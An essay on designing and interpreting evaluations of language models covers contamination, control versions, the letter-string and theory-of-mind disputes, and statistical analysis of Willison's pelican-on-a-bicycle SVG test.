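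The rerun is a fairer test than Alexander's, but a change of five percentage points on 80 prompts, each run once, could easily be chance. The list also has a milder form of the bias that Davis and Marcus found in Alexander's test. They had already removed the prompts that *AI Dungeon* could handle, so they could not detect any deterioration on those. They also reported that the newer version gave far fewer bizarre answers and made subtler errors, an improvement the totals don't show.

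### Whether fixing an example fixes the fault

Marcus gave Alexander a more general answer in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, a post from June 2022. He conceded that newer models were more likely to get any given example right. But he thought they still had the same underlying fault, the lack of a model of the world, and that what mattered was whether failures of the same general kind kept appearing. He added that OpenAI might have put the published examples into its training data.

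Success on a published prompt is weak evidence that a fault has gone. Once the prompt and a discussion of the right answer are online, a model without the ability is more likely to answer correctly, which lowers the likelihood ratio. To find out whether a general fault persists, an evaluator has to write new prompts of the same kind.

It is hard to say what would count against Marcus's position. He offered to bet that if OpenAI gave him and Davis unrestricted access to GPT-4, they would find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. Two determined critics could probably do that whether the model lacked these abilities or had them but used them unreliably, so winning the bet would not have shown which was true. Marcus himself expected that there might be fewer absurd answers per attempt, and a bet on the rate of failure on new prompts would have been more informative.

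He also admitted that he and Davis had so little access to the models that they could develop only "a pretty good hunch", and that no single example was sure to hold up when a model's answers vary. The same caveats apply to Alexander's six prompts.

### Arkoudas's 21 problems

GPT-4 came out in March 2023. That August, *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (Arkoudas, 2023) reported that the model had solved none of 21 reasoning problems. Arkoudas had made up most of them and altered the others so that GPT-4 would be less likely to recognise them.

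Arkoudas's test of GPT-4 fits Marcus's view that the same kind of failure would return in new forms. In 2022, Davis had asked GPT-3 when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again, and GPT-3 answered that it would take at least nine months. Arkoudas told GPT-4 that Mable had a heart rate of 75 at 9 am and a blood pressure of 120/80 at 7 pm, and died at 11 pm, then asked whether she was alive at noon. GPT-4 answered that it was impossible to say for certain, although it had just noted that she was alive at 9 am and 7 pm.

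In one problem, Arkoudas asked GPT-4 for a case in which P implies Q, P is true and Q is false, which is impossible by definition. GPT-4 gave one anyway. When he questioned the example, GPT-4 withdrew it, tried others and conceded that there might be none. He then asked it to prove whether such a case exists, and it gave a supposed proof that one does. This is better evidence than a single wrong answer, because a slip would probably not have survived so many corrections.

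From such errors he concluded that GPT-4 was "utterly incapable of reasoning". He argued that a person who consistently made them under repeated questioning would lack basic logical concepts, and that we would then suspect the person's correct answers came from memorisation or cheating. This inference works for people because certain abilities normally go together in people. Someone who can write a correct proof can almost always tell that a woman who dies at night was alive at noon. Nobody had shown that the same abilities go together in a language model, so GPT-4 might have reasoned well on some problems and very badly on others.

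Arkoudas's problems also tested different things. In one, GPT-4 had to count 27 negation signs in a row. It answered 28, and repeated attempts gave numbers as far off as 50 and 54. Its counting was very unreliable, but a single token may contain several characters, so the failure may have had more to do with tokenization than with logic. Arkoudas said that in his experience the errors tended to recur, but he did not report how often for each problem. His results support the claim that GPT-4 in August 2023 was unreliable at simple deduction, but not his description of it as "utterly incapable", which would require it to fail at deduction generally. He also credited it with "occasional flashes of analytical brilliance".

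Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the 21 problems on later models. Success on them now would be weak evidence because they have been public for three years.

### What Davis found in 2025

Davis's later work gives a better idea of what has changed. *Reports on Informal Experiments*, a list of tests on his website, ranges from simple sentences that Google Translate got wrong in 2016, through the GPT-3 stories, to university mathematics and science. Some of these collections are more selective than others. He described *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022) as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure" and left out about ten correct answers to one of its stories.

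In June 2025 Davis, who called himself a "notorious AI-skeptic", tried three versions of ChatGPT on 20 mathematics problems, 17 of them new. The misread geometry question came from this study. He meant the problems to be technically easy but unusual. He reported that o4-mini-high scored about 83% with web search and 65% without it, and that o3 scored between 68% and 78%, depending on how much partial credit one gives. He guessed that a capable mathematics student with suitable software would get 80% to 90%, but he tested no students.

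He concluded that it would now be laborious to collect many such problems that the best version gets wrong. That is a considerable change from 2022, when Marcus thought that anyone who tried could easily break these models. His conclusion is evidence against the broader expectation that a determined critic would always find failures easily, because he was trying to find them. It does not show that the models of 2025 had overcome the faults in the GPT-3 stories, because mathematics problems test something else.

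Some of the remaining errors are more informative than an isolated failure. In one problem, a satellite passes directly above a point at 40 degrees north, and the task is to find when it will next cross the plane containing that circle of latitude. These are different positions, because a satellite directly above that latitude is far north of the plane. All three versions treated them as the same. Davis then added information to the problem, and all three confused the positions again, this time in the opposite way. An unlucky sample or a single unlucky wording would not easily explain six such errors, although they all come from one problem and three closely related systems.

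## Choosing prompts and control versions

Davis learned more from changing the satellite problem and asking again than he would have from a single wrong answer. Correct answers also need to be tested with changed versions of the problem. The evaluator has to work out how a model without the claimed ability could still reach the right answer, and choose prompts on which those methods would fail.

### How a model can be right without the ability

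Data contamination is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. If the training data included a web page with a riddle and its solution, the model may reproduce the solution without working it out.

A model can also answer an item it has never seen by adapting the answers to similar ones, which the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval. Many websites carry the riddle of the farmer ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. A model given the same riddle with a fox, a hen and a sack of grain could keep the usual order of crossings and swap in the new names. Its correct answer would not be evidence that it can plan.

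A shortcut is a feature of test items that correlates with the right answer, so a system can use it instead of the ability being tested. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, noticed a possible shortcut in 18 story problems from psychology. The solver reads a story and picks which of two others is the better analogy, meaning the one whose events cause one another in the same way. In many of the problems, the right story also resembled the first one sentence by sentence, and the wrong story did not. A solver could therefore compare sentences and ignore causes. When Lewis and Mitchell rewrote the right stories to remove the resemblance, GPT-4's score fell from 31 to 26 out of 36, and human volunteers' accuracy fell from 78% to 70%. People may have been using the shortcut too, and 18 stories are too few to tell whether GPT-4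 relied on it more.

### Practical checks

Writing new items prevents word-for-word copying but not approximate retrieval. The evaluator should therefore search the web for distinctive phrases from each item, then for puzzles with the same structure but different names and numbers. Finding nothing is only mildly reassuring. Hodel and West (2023) point out in *Response* that even with access to a model's training data, confirming that it contains no related example would be nearly impossible. They also regard asking the model whether it knows a type of problem as weak evidence, because the answers are ambiguous.

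New items remain new only while they are private, and using them as prompts carries the risk Davis warns about, that users' prompts end up in training data. So it is sensible to explore with one set of items and keep another unused until the final test.

The evaluator should also change details that ought not to matter, such as names, objects, numbers and the order of the answer options. In the story problems, GPT-4 was right 18 times out of 18 when the correct story came first and 13 out of 18 when it came second. People scored 78% either way. An evaluator who always put the correct story first would have reported a perfect score for GPT-4. Some prompts are easy to vary systematically, for instance by asking for a drawing of each animal-vehicle pair in a grid.

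### Clever Hans

The standard example of a good control experiment involves Clever Hans, a horse that Germans hailed in 1904 as the first thinking animal. He answered questions by tapping a hoof, and seemed able to do arithmetic, read a clock, recognise playing cards and name the composer of a piece of music. Many people suspected that his trainer was secretly giving him the answers, but Hans could perform when the trainer was absent. An official study that year concluded that his abilities were genuine.

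By 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had found that Hans could not answer when the questioner did not know the answer, or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. A horse that could add would not need a questioner who knew the answer or a view of the questioner's face. Pfungst concluded that Hans was reading slight changes in people's faces that told him when to stop tapping. The questioners made these changes involuntarily, and Hans could still read Pfungst's face when Pfungst tried to suppress them.

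Sending the trainer away was also a control, but it only ruled out help from the trainer. Any questioner who knew the answer could give Hans the same cues. A control rules out only the explanation it was designed to test, so the evaluator has to think of the right explanation first.

Mitchell retells the case in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her keynote lecture at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference. She thinks researchers should test AI models in the way psychologists test babies and animals, whose minds are also unfamiliar, and she offers six principles:

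1. Be aware of your own tendency to see human traits in other things.
2. Doubt other people's hypotheses and your own, and design controls for rival explanations.
3. Vary the test items to see whether the ability is robust.
4. Ask what mechanism produces the answers.
5. Distinguish lacking an ability from being unable to show it.
6. Analyse the errors, and treat negative results as worth having.

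Melanie Mitchell says that AI researchers largely neglect controls for rival explanations, which she considers perhaps the most important part of evaluation. How a system reaches an answer also matters, because it can get the right answer by the wrong rule, as her group found with the grid puzzles of ConceptARC.

Another of Mitchell's examples shows that even careful researchers can miss a rival explanation. In a 2007 study, infants watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down, and almost all of them reached for the helper. The researchers had checked that the infants did not simply like upward movement. In 2012, another research group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes. When they made it bounce in both kinds of scene, the infants chose each puppet about equally often. One of the original researchers replied in 2015 that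 the new scenes might have obscured what the climber was trying to do. In 2024, researchers at 37 laboratories repeated the original experiment with many more infants and found no significant preference.

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can work out prices from a description. In a familiar puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, although many people answer 10 cents.

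For a reworded version, the evaluator asks about a stapler and a pen that cost $3.40 together, where the stapler costs $3 more than the pen. The method is the same, and the pen costs 20 cents. For a version whose answer changes, the evaluator removes "more than the ball" from the bat-and-ball question, so that the bat costs $1 and the ball does cost 10 cents.

| Familiar puzzle | Reworded version | Changed version | Likely explanation |
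|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents (right) | 20 cents (right) | 10 cents (right) | The model reads the description and does the sum |
| 5 cents (right) | Wrong | 5 cents (wrong) | It recalls the familiar answer |
| 5 cents (right) | 20 cents (right) | 5 cents (wrong) | It recognises the type of puzzle and does not check whether the usual method fits |
| 10 cents (wrong) | 40 cents (wrong) | 10 cents (right) | It subtracts one number from the other |
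| 5 cents (right) | 40 cents (wrong) | 10 cents (right) | It recalls the familiar answer and otherwise subtracts |

The total score would hide some of these differences, because a model that applies the usual method everywhere gets two out of three, and so does one that mixes recall with subtraction. The changed version alone would also be a poor test, because plain subtraction solves it. Three right answers fit the claimed ability best, but the evaluator would still need repeated runs and several puzzles built the same way.

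### The dispute over letter-string analogies

The longest argument about control versions for language models concerns letter-string analogies, such as "If abcd changes to abce, what should ijkl change to?" Most people answer ijkm. Researchers use these puzzles to study analogical reasoning because solving them takes very little knowledge beyond the order of the alphabet.

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023) compared GPT-3 with students at the University of California, Los Angeles, on four kinds of analogy problem. On letter strings, GPT-3's odds of answering correctly were 1.76 times those of 57 students. GPT-3 also beat the average of 40 students on digit matrices, in which the solver fills the last cell of a three-by-three grid of numbers. Webb and colleagues invented this task for the study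 so that neither people nor models could have seen it before. They concluded that models such as GPT-3 had acquired a broad ability to solve analogies zero-shot, that is, without training on the task.

Hodel and West objected that GPT-3 might have learned from web pages that discuss letter-string problems. They put the alphabet in a random order, gave GPT-3 the new order in the prompt, and made some of the steps two letters long instead of one. GPT-3 got fewer than 10% right on four of the six types of problem. It did about as well as before on the other two, removing a repeated letter and sorting, which don't require finding a new letter in the alphabet.

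Lewis and Mitchell then ran a larger study. They made 28 alphabets by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and others by replacing the letters with symbols. They recruited 263 people online and tested three GPT models. On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets including the normal one, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did much worse when the alphabet changed, especially with symbols. The contrast was weaker on harder problems, where the second string also differed from the first in some other way, such as running backwards. People got 36% of these right and GPT-3 got 33%.

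They also altered the digit matrices. When the empty cell could be anywhere in the grid, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. But when symbols replaced the digits, GPT-4 still got 79% right. Memorized number sequences would not explain that result. The models may have depended more on the layout, since a blank in the last cell lets a model simply continue the text.

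Webb, Holyoak and Lu, who wrote the original paper, replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2025) that a shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy, because the solver has to work out how far apart two letters are. GPT-4 alone solved 21.7% of their shuffled problems. When it could write and run code, they found no statistically significant difference between its accuracy and people's. It used the code only to find the letters' positions, without being told to. The same system solved 22.5% when told not to run code, so the improvement came from the code rather than some other feature of the system.

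In a preprint of the reply, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) also addressed contamination. Hodel and West had published their problems before the training cutoff of this version of GPT-4, so the model might have been trained on them. Webb and colleagues therefore wrote problems with another shuffled alphabet, and GPT-4 with code did almost as well on those. A weakness of the preprint is that they tested GPT-4 with code on only 120 problems and, when it declined to answer one, reran it until it answered.

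Lewis and Mitchell rejected the counting explanation because you can see which letter follows b in a shuffled alphabet without knowing that b is the sixth letter. They had also checked that the models could do this. GPT-4 always named the next letter correctly, and when letters had moved, it named the previous one correctly 97% of the time.

However, this check left out a step. To solve a problem, the model must work out how far the last letter of the example has moved, then apply the same move to the new string. Lewis and Mitchell asked which letter comes next, not how far apart two letters are. When Webb and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the distance between two letters, it was right only 10.8% of the time. GPT-4 may therefore have failed at measuring the change rather than at seeing the analogy.

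The reply makes it less likely that GPT-4 was only matching familiar strings, but the claim it defends has changed from GPT-3 answering directly in 2022 to GPT-4 in 2025 using a tool that turns letters into ordinary numbers, which GPT-4 has been trained on extensively. Webb and colleagues argue that people also solve unfamiliar problems by turning them into familiar ones. That is a fair defence of the whole system, but it doesn't support the earlier claim that GPT-3 had a robust ability on its own.

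Later work has not settled the question. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026) gave easy letter-string problems to 62 adults, 42 children aged seven to nine, and four models from 2024. Each problem had versions in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a list of symbols.

| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
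| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

GPT-4o and Llama beat the children with the familiar alphabet, but all four models scored well below them with symbols. The models' answers were limited to ten tokens, too few to work through a problem in writing. The children had no such limit, and the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 normally write out many steps before they answer. The study is good evidence that the four models tested could not transfer the skill when answering immediately, but it provides little evidence about what current models can do.

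The result also depends on the kind of analogy. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, a 2025 survey, describes an experiment by Musker and colleagues in which Claude 3 matched people on problems involving word meanings, but GPT-4 and a large Llama model did not. The survey cautions that this was a single experimental set-up.

### The dispute over theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe, want or know. Psychologists often test it in children with false-belief stories, in which a character believes something that the child knows is false.

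In February 2023, Michal Kosinski reported in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* that a November 2022 version of GPT-3 solved 93% of theory-of-mind tasks, about as many as nine-year-old children. In one story, a bag is full of popcorn but its label says "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag and can't see inside it. She reads the label, and the model has to predict what she believes is in the bag. Kosinski wrote new stories for the study, but the plot is a standard one in psychology, so the model could still have used approximate retrieval.

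Within weeks, Tomer Ullman of Harvard University published *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). He made small changes that reversed the right answer, like the change to a bat that costs $1. In one version, the bag was transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn, but the model still predicted that she would believe it held chocolate. In others, Sam could not read, or had filled the bag herself. The model often gave the answer that fitted the familiar story. A failure with the transparent bag alone could come from a poor grasp of transparency rather than of belief, so it helps to alter a story in several unrelated ways, as Ullman did.

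Ullman argued that researchers should be sceptical by default and give failures like these more weight than a high average score. That is reasonable when the claim is that a model has a robust theory of mind. But the failures show only that the original stories were not an adequate test of whether the model tracks beliefs, not that it never does.

Kosinski's later version of the study, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024), had much better controls. Each of the 40 tasks included a false-belief story, three similar stories in which the character's belief was true, and reversed versions of all four. A model had to get all eight right to pass the task. The November 2022 version of GPT-3, which had scored 93% in the first study, passed 20% of the tasks. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 passed 75%, which Kosinski compared with the performance of six-year-olds in past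 studies.

Part of the fall from 93% to 20% comes from the scoring, because a model passes a task only if it gets all eight stories right. If it gets each story right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it passes with probability p⁸. A model that is right on 82% of stories would then pass only about 20% of tasks (0.82⁸ ≈ 0.20), and a pass rate of 75% corresponds to about 96.5% per story. These figures are only a guide, because errors on related stories are unlikely to be independent. The rule makes passing by guessing very unlikely, but it also means that the pass rates shouldn't be compared directly with children's scores on single stories.

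In *Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans* (2024), James Strachan and colleagues compared three models with 1,907 people on tests of false beliefs, irony, hints, misdirection and faux pas. They wrote new items to guard against contamination. GPT-4 matched or exceeded people on false beliefs, hints and misdirection but did badly on faux pas, which requires recognising that a speaker did not know a remark would hurt. Llama 2 seemed to do better than people on faux pas.

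The researchers then ran controls on both surprising results. GPT-4 did well when asked whether it was more likely that the speaker had known or had not known. It had apparently made the inference in the original test but avoided giving a definite answer, so its raw score was too low. Llama 2's raw score was too high, probably because of a shortcut, since it tended to say that the speaker did not know even when the story suggested otherwise.

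These experiments tested models released by 2023, so the failures are not evidence about 2026 models. Success on the original stories would now be weak evidence, as would success on Arkoudas's problems.

### Whether altered items are fair

An altered item may be harder than the original for reasons unrelated to the claimed ability. The GPT-3 study's first author raised this objection when Hodel and West showed him their shuffled alphabets, and predicted that people would also find them much harder. Hodel and West then tested 121 students, who did about as well on the altered problems as on the originals, which answered the objection. They used the human scores only to check the items, and did not treat a model's scoring above or below people as proof of anything about its reasoning. Adults outscore children on such tests, for example, but this doesn't mean that children cannot reason.

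Test problems can also be ambiguous. In one of the shuffled alphabets, xklyw changes to xylkw, and the solver has to change hrqaj in the same way. The intended rule is to sort the letters into that alphabet's order, which gives jrqah. But swapping the second and fourth letters also fits the example, and that gives haqrj. Webb and colleagues found that 38% of the errors GPT-4 made with code followed a valid alternative rule of this kind, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

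Human testing also helps here. If nearly everyone gives the same answer, the evaluator can reasonably treat it as the expected one. If people split between two answers, the evaluator should rewrite the item or accept both, and should decide this before seeing the model's answers. Even then, an unusual answer may be valid. Stevenson and colleagues found that the models sometimes copied the literal letter from the example. They counted this as an error because people prefer the other rule, but accepted that it could also be a correct solution.

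Testing an item on people cannot show that it is fair to a model, because an item that is easy for people may require a skill that the model lacks and that the item is not meant to test. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, gives the example of a dog that scores zero on a written intelligence test because it cannot read. Trouble with counting may similarly have lowered models' scores on the letter-string problems. The evaluator can check by testing the model on each step separately, including steps people do without noticing, such as working out how far apart two letters are.

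## Repeating and varying a prompt: the pelican drawing test

Since October 2024, the programmer Simon Willison has sent the same request to almost every major new language model: "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". He usually runs it once per model and posts the drawing on his blog. In *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (July 2026), Dylan Castillo turned the request into an experiment by changing the animal and the vehicle, repeating every prompt and scoring all the drawings the same way.

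### What the prompt is for

SVG is a format that describes a picture in code, as shapes with positions and colours, so a model that produces only text can draw in it. In *Pelicans on a bicycle*, Willison (2024) asked 16 models for an SVG of a pelican on a bicycle. He chose the scene because he likes pelicans and was pretty sure that no SVG files of one on a bicycle were yet online for developers to have collected as training data. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet drew two circles joined by a triangle, with a grey oval on top for the bird.

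A pelican riding a bicycle is hard to draw because the parts of a bicycle have to connect in the right way, pelicans have an awkward shape, and their bodies are not made for pedalling. Willison's talk on the models of early 2025, *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, describes how he ranked about 30 drawings once there were too many to compare by hand. He had GPT-4.1 Mini pick the better drawing in each of 500 pairs, which cost him 18 cents in total.

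Willison has always called the test a joke about how absurdly hard it is to compare models. In July 2026, he told readers in *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark* (Willison, 2026) not to compare models with it, and listed his more modest uses for it. It makes him run each new model, gives him a rough idea of the cost, and confirms that the model can write valid SVG with some grasp of geometry. He also finds it interesting to compare successive releases from the same model family.

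A single run is often enough for these purposes, and it doesn't require judging the drawing. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used 13,241 reasoning tokens before it drew its pelican, which cost 25 cents. The prompt came to 95 input tokens, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's software counts it as 10 to 30. When Willison sent only the word "hi", the input came to 86 tokens, so he suspects that about 85 tokens of hidden instructions precede every prompt.

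### Whether laboratories train for it

The prompt is now so well known that readers regularly ask Willison how he knows that AI companies aren't training for it. His fullest answer, published in November 2025, is *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (Willison, 2025). He argued that a company would get caught, because if a model drew an excellent pelican, he would test it with other creatures and vehicles. He added that even the best models still drew "laughably awful" pelicans, so any such training was going badly. He also quoted Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI as saying that the company does not "hill climb" on SVG art, meaning that it does not keep adjusting its models to improve at such drawings.

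The denial comes from one employee and covers only that employee's company. The point about awful drawings was always weak, since they might have been even worse without training, and it is now also out of date. By November 2026, Willison (2026) was saying in *161 posts tagged “pelican-riding-a-bicycle”*, a running collection whose title changes with the number of posts, that the pelicans from Google's Gemini models had all been great for a while.

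The argument about getting caught is better, but it depends on someone doing the check. *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican than Claude Opus* (Willison, 2026) describes one such check from April 2026. A small Qwen model from Alibaba had drawn a better pelican than Claude Opus 4.7, and Willison felt "a little glint of suspicion". He then asked both models for a flamingo riding a unicycle, a prompt he had kept secret for such an occasion, and again preferred Qwen's drawing. This counts against the idea that Qwen could draw only the famous scene, but he compared just one drawing per model, and the prompt is no longer secret.

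The companies know about the test. In September 2026, Willison (2026), in *Introducing GPT-6 Astra for developers*, spotted a pelican on a bicycle in OpenAI's video about the model. Google had gone further in February, when Jeff Dean, who leads its work on Gemini, posted a video with a cycling pelican, a frog on a penny-farthing, a giraffe driving a tiny car and several others. Willison thinks Google may have optimised Gemini for drawing any animal on any vehicle. A model trained that way would pass his check with a flamingo as easily as a model that was good at drawing in general.

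### What to fix and record

Before repeating a prompt, the evaluator has to make sure the test will be the same each time. Willison's posts include examples of almost everything that can change.

Differences in wording are the easiest to overlook. In *155 posts tagged “pelican-riding-a-bicycle”*, an earlier version of his collection, Willison (2026) shows that he asked the Chinese model GLM-5.1 for a pelican "on" a bicycle instead of "riding" one. That probably made little difference, but a longer, more detailed prompt certainly changed the result when he tried one on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The standard prompt had produced a white cartoon bird with a cap and scarf, while the detailed one produced a brown pelican with realistic plumage on a plain background.

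A model's name may not identify the version tested, because a company can update a model without renaming it. A dated version is more reliable, such as the "o1-pro-2025-03-19" in a log that Willison posted under his username, simonw (2025). People who run models on their own computers often use compressed files that store the model's numbers less precisely. Willison's copy of Qwen3.6-27B took up 16.8 GB, while the full model takes up 55.6 GB, so a poor drawing from the copy might be due to the compression.

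The evaluator should also record the temperature. Willison ran Qwen3.6-27B at 0.6, and Castillo used 1.0 for all seven of his models. But one of the seven was Claude Sonnet 5, and Willison reports that Anthropic no longer supports a temperature setting for it, so 1.0 was presumably a default that Castillo could not change.

Many recent models also have a setting for reasoning effort, which affects how much text they generate before answering. According to Willison (2026), in *163 posts tagged “pelican-riding-a-bicycle”*, Gemini 4 Hydrogen used 5,311 output tokens on a plain drawing at its "high" setting. At "xhigh" it used 31,477, cost six times as much and drew a pelican that rivalled those of a more expensive Gemini model. A higher setting does not always use more tokens, however. Mistral Large 4 used fewer at "high" than at "none", so the evaluator should record the token count as well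 as the setting.

At the highest effort setting, "max", a model can also run out of tokens before it draws anything, as Claude Fable 5.2 did after using 128,000 tokens on thinking. The evaluator should decide in advance whether to count such a run as a failure, since leaving it out would make the model look more reliable than it is.

The record should also include the tools, any hidden context, and the harness, which is the software that manages them. When Willison asked ChatGPT to dress his dog in a pelican costume, it added an unwanted sign for Half Moon Bay, which he traced to a feature that draws on earlier conversations. The evaluator's own software can also cause errors. In August 2026, Willison blamed Gemini 3.7 Flash for an invalid drawing, then found that the bug was in the program he used to display it.

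Finally, the date shows how long the prompt has been public. Willison's reason for expecting no such drawings in the training data was plausible in October 2024, before he had published any. Logging software can save much of this automatically. For example, a log from June (simonw, 2026) includes the time to the second, the model's name and the exact prompt.

### How many successes are enough

With the settings fixed, the evaluator can run the prompt several times and count the successes. This requires a definition of success that someone else could apply, so "one leg on each side of the bicycle frame" is a much better criterion than "a good pelican". Willison noticed that GPT-6 Astra does not reliably place the pelican's legs this way unless it runs at maximum effort.

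Suppose that every run succeeds. If the true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of n successes in n runs is pⁿ. When p is low, a perfect record is unlikely. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of p at which a perfect record would have a probability of exactly 5%:

pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

| Successes in a row | Lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
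| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

Three good drawings out of three are therefore compatible with a model that fails more than half the time. To support a claim of 95% reliability, the evaluator needs 59 successes with no failures, or 93 runs if one of them fails. Nine successes out of ten give a lower bound of about 61%. The bound means that if the true rate were any lower, a record this good would turn up less than 5% of the time, which is different from a 95% chance that the true rate is higher.

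In February 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 drew its pelican with a top hat. Willison ran the prompt again, got another top hat and joked that the model "apparently loves top hats". People also draw serious conclusions from samples this small. Two top hats in two drawings give a lower bound of 22% on how often they appear, so fewer than a quarter of Sonnet 4.6's pelicans might have one.

The formula also assumes that the evaluator chose the number of runs in advance. Someone who keeps running the prompt until the results look good, or starts counting after the first failure, will get a bound that is too high.

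### Why more runs do not replace more prompts

If the evaluator wants to know how well a model draws animals on vehicles in general, the choice of prompt also adds random error, and repeating the same prompt does not reduce that error.

This can be put in numbers. Let B be the standard deviation of a model's average score from one prompt to another, and R the standard deviation from one run to another of the same prompt. If the evaluator picks k prompts at random and runs each one m times, the standard error of the overall average is

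√(B²/k + R²/(k × m))

Running the same prompt more times shrinks only the second term. Suppose that B and R are both half a point on a five-point scale, and that the evaluator has 144 drawings to work with. Running one prompt 144 times gives a standard error of 0.50, hardly better than a few runs would give. Running 48 prompts three times each gives 0.08. Castillo used the second design, with 144 drawings from each model, although he chose his animals and vehicles by hand and says he was not very rigorous about it.

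### Castillo's 1,008 drawings

Castillo combined eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat). He chose the flamingo and heron because they resemble pelicans, and the whale because it was as different from a pelican as he could get. He chose the cat, otter and raccoon because he expected them to be easy, and the antelope because he expected it to be hard. Apart from the animal and vehicle, his wording was almost identical to Willison's.

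He gave the 48 prompts to seven models, each from a different company: Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GLM-5.2, GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.5 and Qwen3.7-Max. He ran each prompt three times per model, which produced 1,008 drawings, and the study cost about $80. Eleven times, a model returned no drawing or one that would not display, and he ran the prompt again. His scores therefore measure the quality of valid drawings and show little about how often a model fails to produce one.

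Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judged each picture separately, rating the animal, the vehicle and the coherence of the action from 1 to 5. The average of the three ratings is the judge score.

If companies had trained their models on the famous prompt, one might expect pelicans and bicycles to score unusually well. Pelicans came sixth of the eight animals, bicycles came fifth of the six vehicles, and the pelican on a bicycle came 42nd of the 48 combinations. These rankings don't rule out such training, because a pelican on a bicycle may be harder to draw than a cat on a skateboard. The judge found a missing or disconnected part in two-thirds of the bicycle drawings.

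The word "plane" in one of the prompts was also ambiguous. Several models took it to mean a flat surface and drew the animal standing on it. A second AI model, which listed the contents of each picture, found no vehicle in 25 of the 168 plane drawings. Castillo says he should have written "airplane". Planes ranked last among the vehicles partly because of this ambiguity, so bicycles, which ranked second from last, might have ranked last if the prompt had been clear.

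### Separating difficulty from special skill

Castillo used a regression to separate a combination's difficulty from a particular model's skill at it. In outline, it splits each score into five parts, plus random variation:

score = model's general level + difficulty of the combination + model's pelican effect + model's bicycle effect + model's effect for a pelican on a bicycle

The difficulty of each combination is estimated from how all seven models do on it. The last three parts measure how far one model departs from the average model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model beats the average by 0.2 points on drawings with neither a pelican nor a bicycle. It leads by 0.3 when it draws pelicans on other vehicles, so its pelican effect is 0.1. It leads by 0.4 when it draws other animals on bicycles, so its bicycle effect is 0.2. If the model has no special advantage at drawing a pelican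 on a bicycle, it should lead there by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.2, or 0.5 points. If it leads by 0.9, the remaining 0.4 is what we would expect if the company had trained it on that exact scene.

Castillo estimated the three effects for each model. The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if the true effect were zero.

| Effect | Drawings per model | Estimates, in judge points | Smallest reported p-value |
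|---|---|---|---|
| Pelicans | 18 | −0.11 to +0.14 | 0.25 |
| Bicycles | 24 | −0.18 (Grok 4.5) to +0.27 (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 0.022 (Gemini 3.5 Flash) |
| Pelican on a bicycle | 3 | Highest +0.35 (GLM-5.2) | 0.12 (GLM-5.2) |

None of the seven models had a statistically significant advantage on the famous scene. GLM-5.2 came closest. Before doing any analysis, Castillo thought its first pelican on a bicycle looked slightly better than its other drawings, although he also liked its heron on a skateboard.

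### One significant result among 21

Only the bicycle effect for Gemini 3.5 Flash had a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. Someone who reported only this result could claim that the model is suspiciously good at drawing bicycles.

Castillo ran 21 tests, three for each model. If every true effect were zero, each test would still have a 5% chance of being significant, so he should expect about one false positive (21 × 0.05). If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95²¹, or about 66%. They are not quite independent, because the regression compares every model with the same average, but a single significant result would still be unsurprising.

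The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes 0.05/21, or about 0.002, and Gemini's p-value of 0.022 is far above it. The correction is strict, so it makes real effects easier to miss. Google is the only company whose staff Willison knows have worked on SVG drawing, which makes a real effect somewhat more plausible for Gemini than for the others. Castillo's data suggested this hypothesis, so testing it properly would require new drawings, with Gemini's bicycles chosen in advance as the only comparison.

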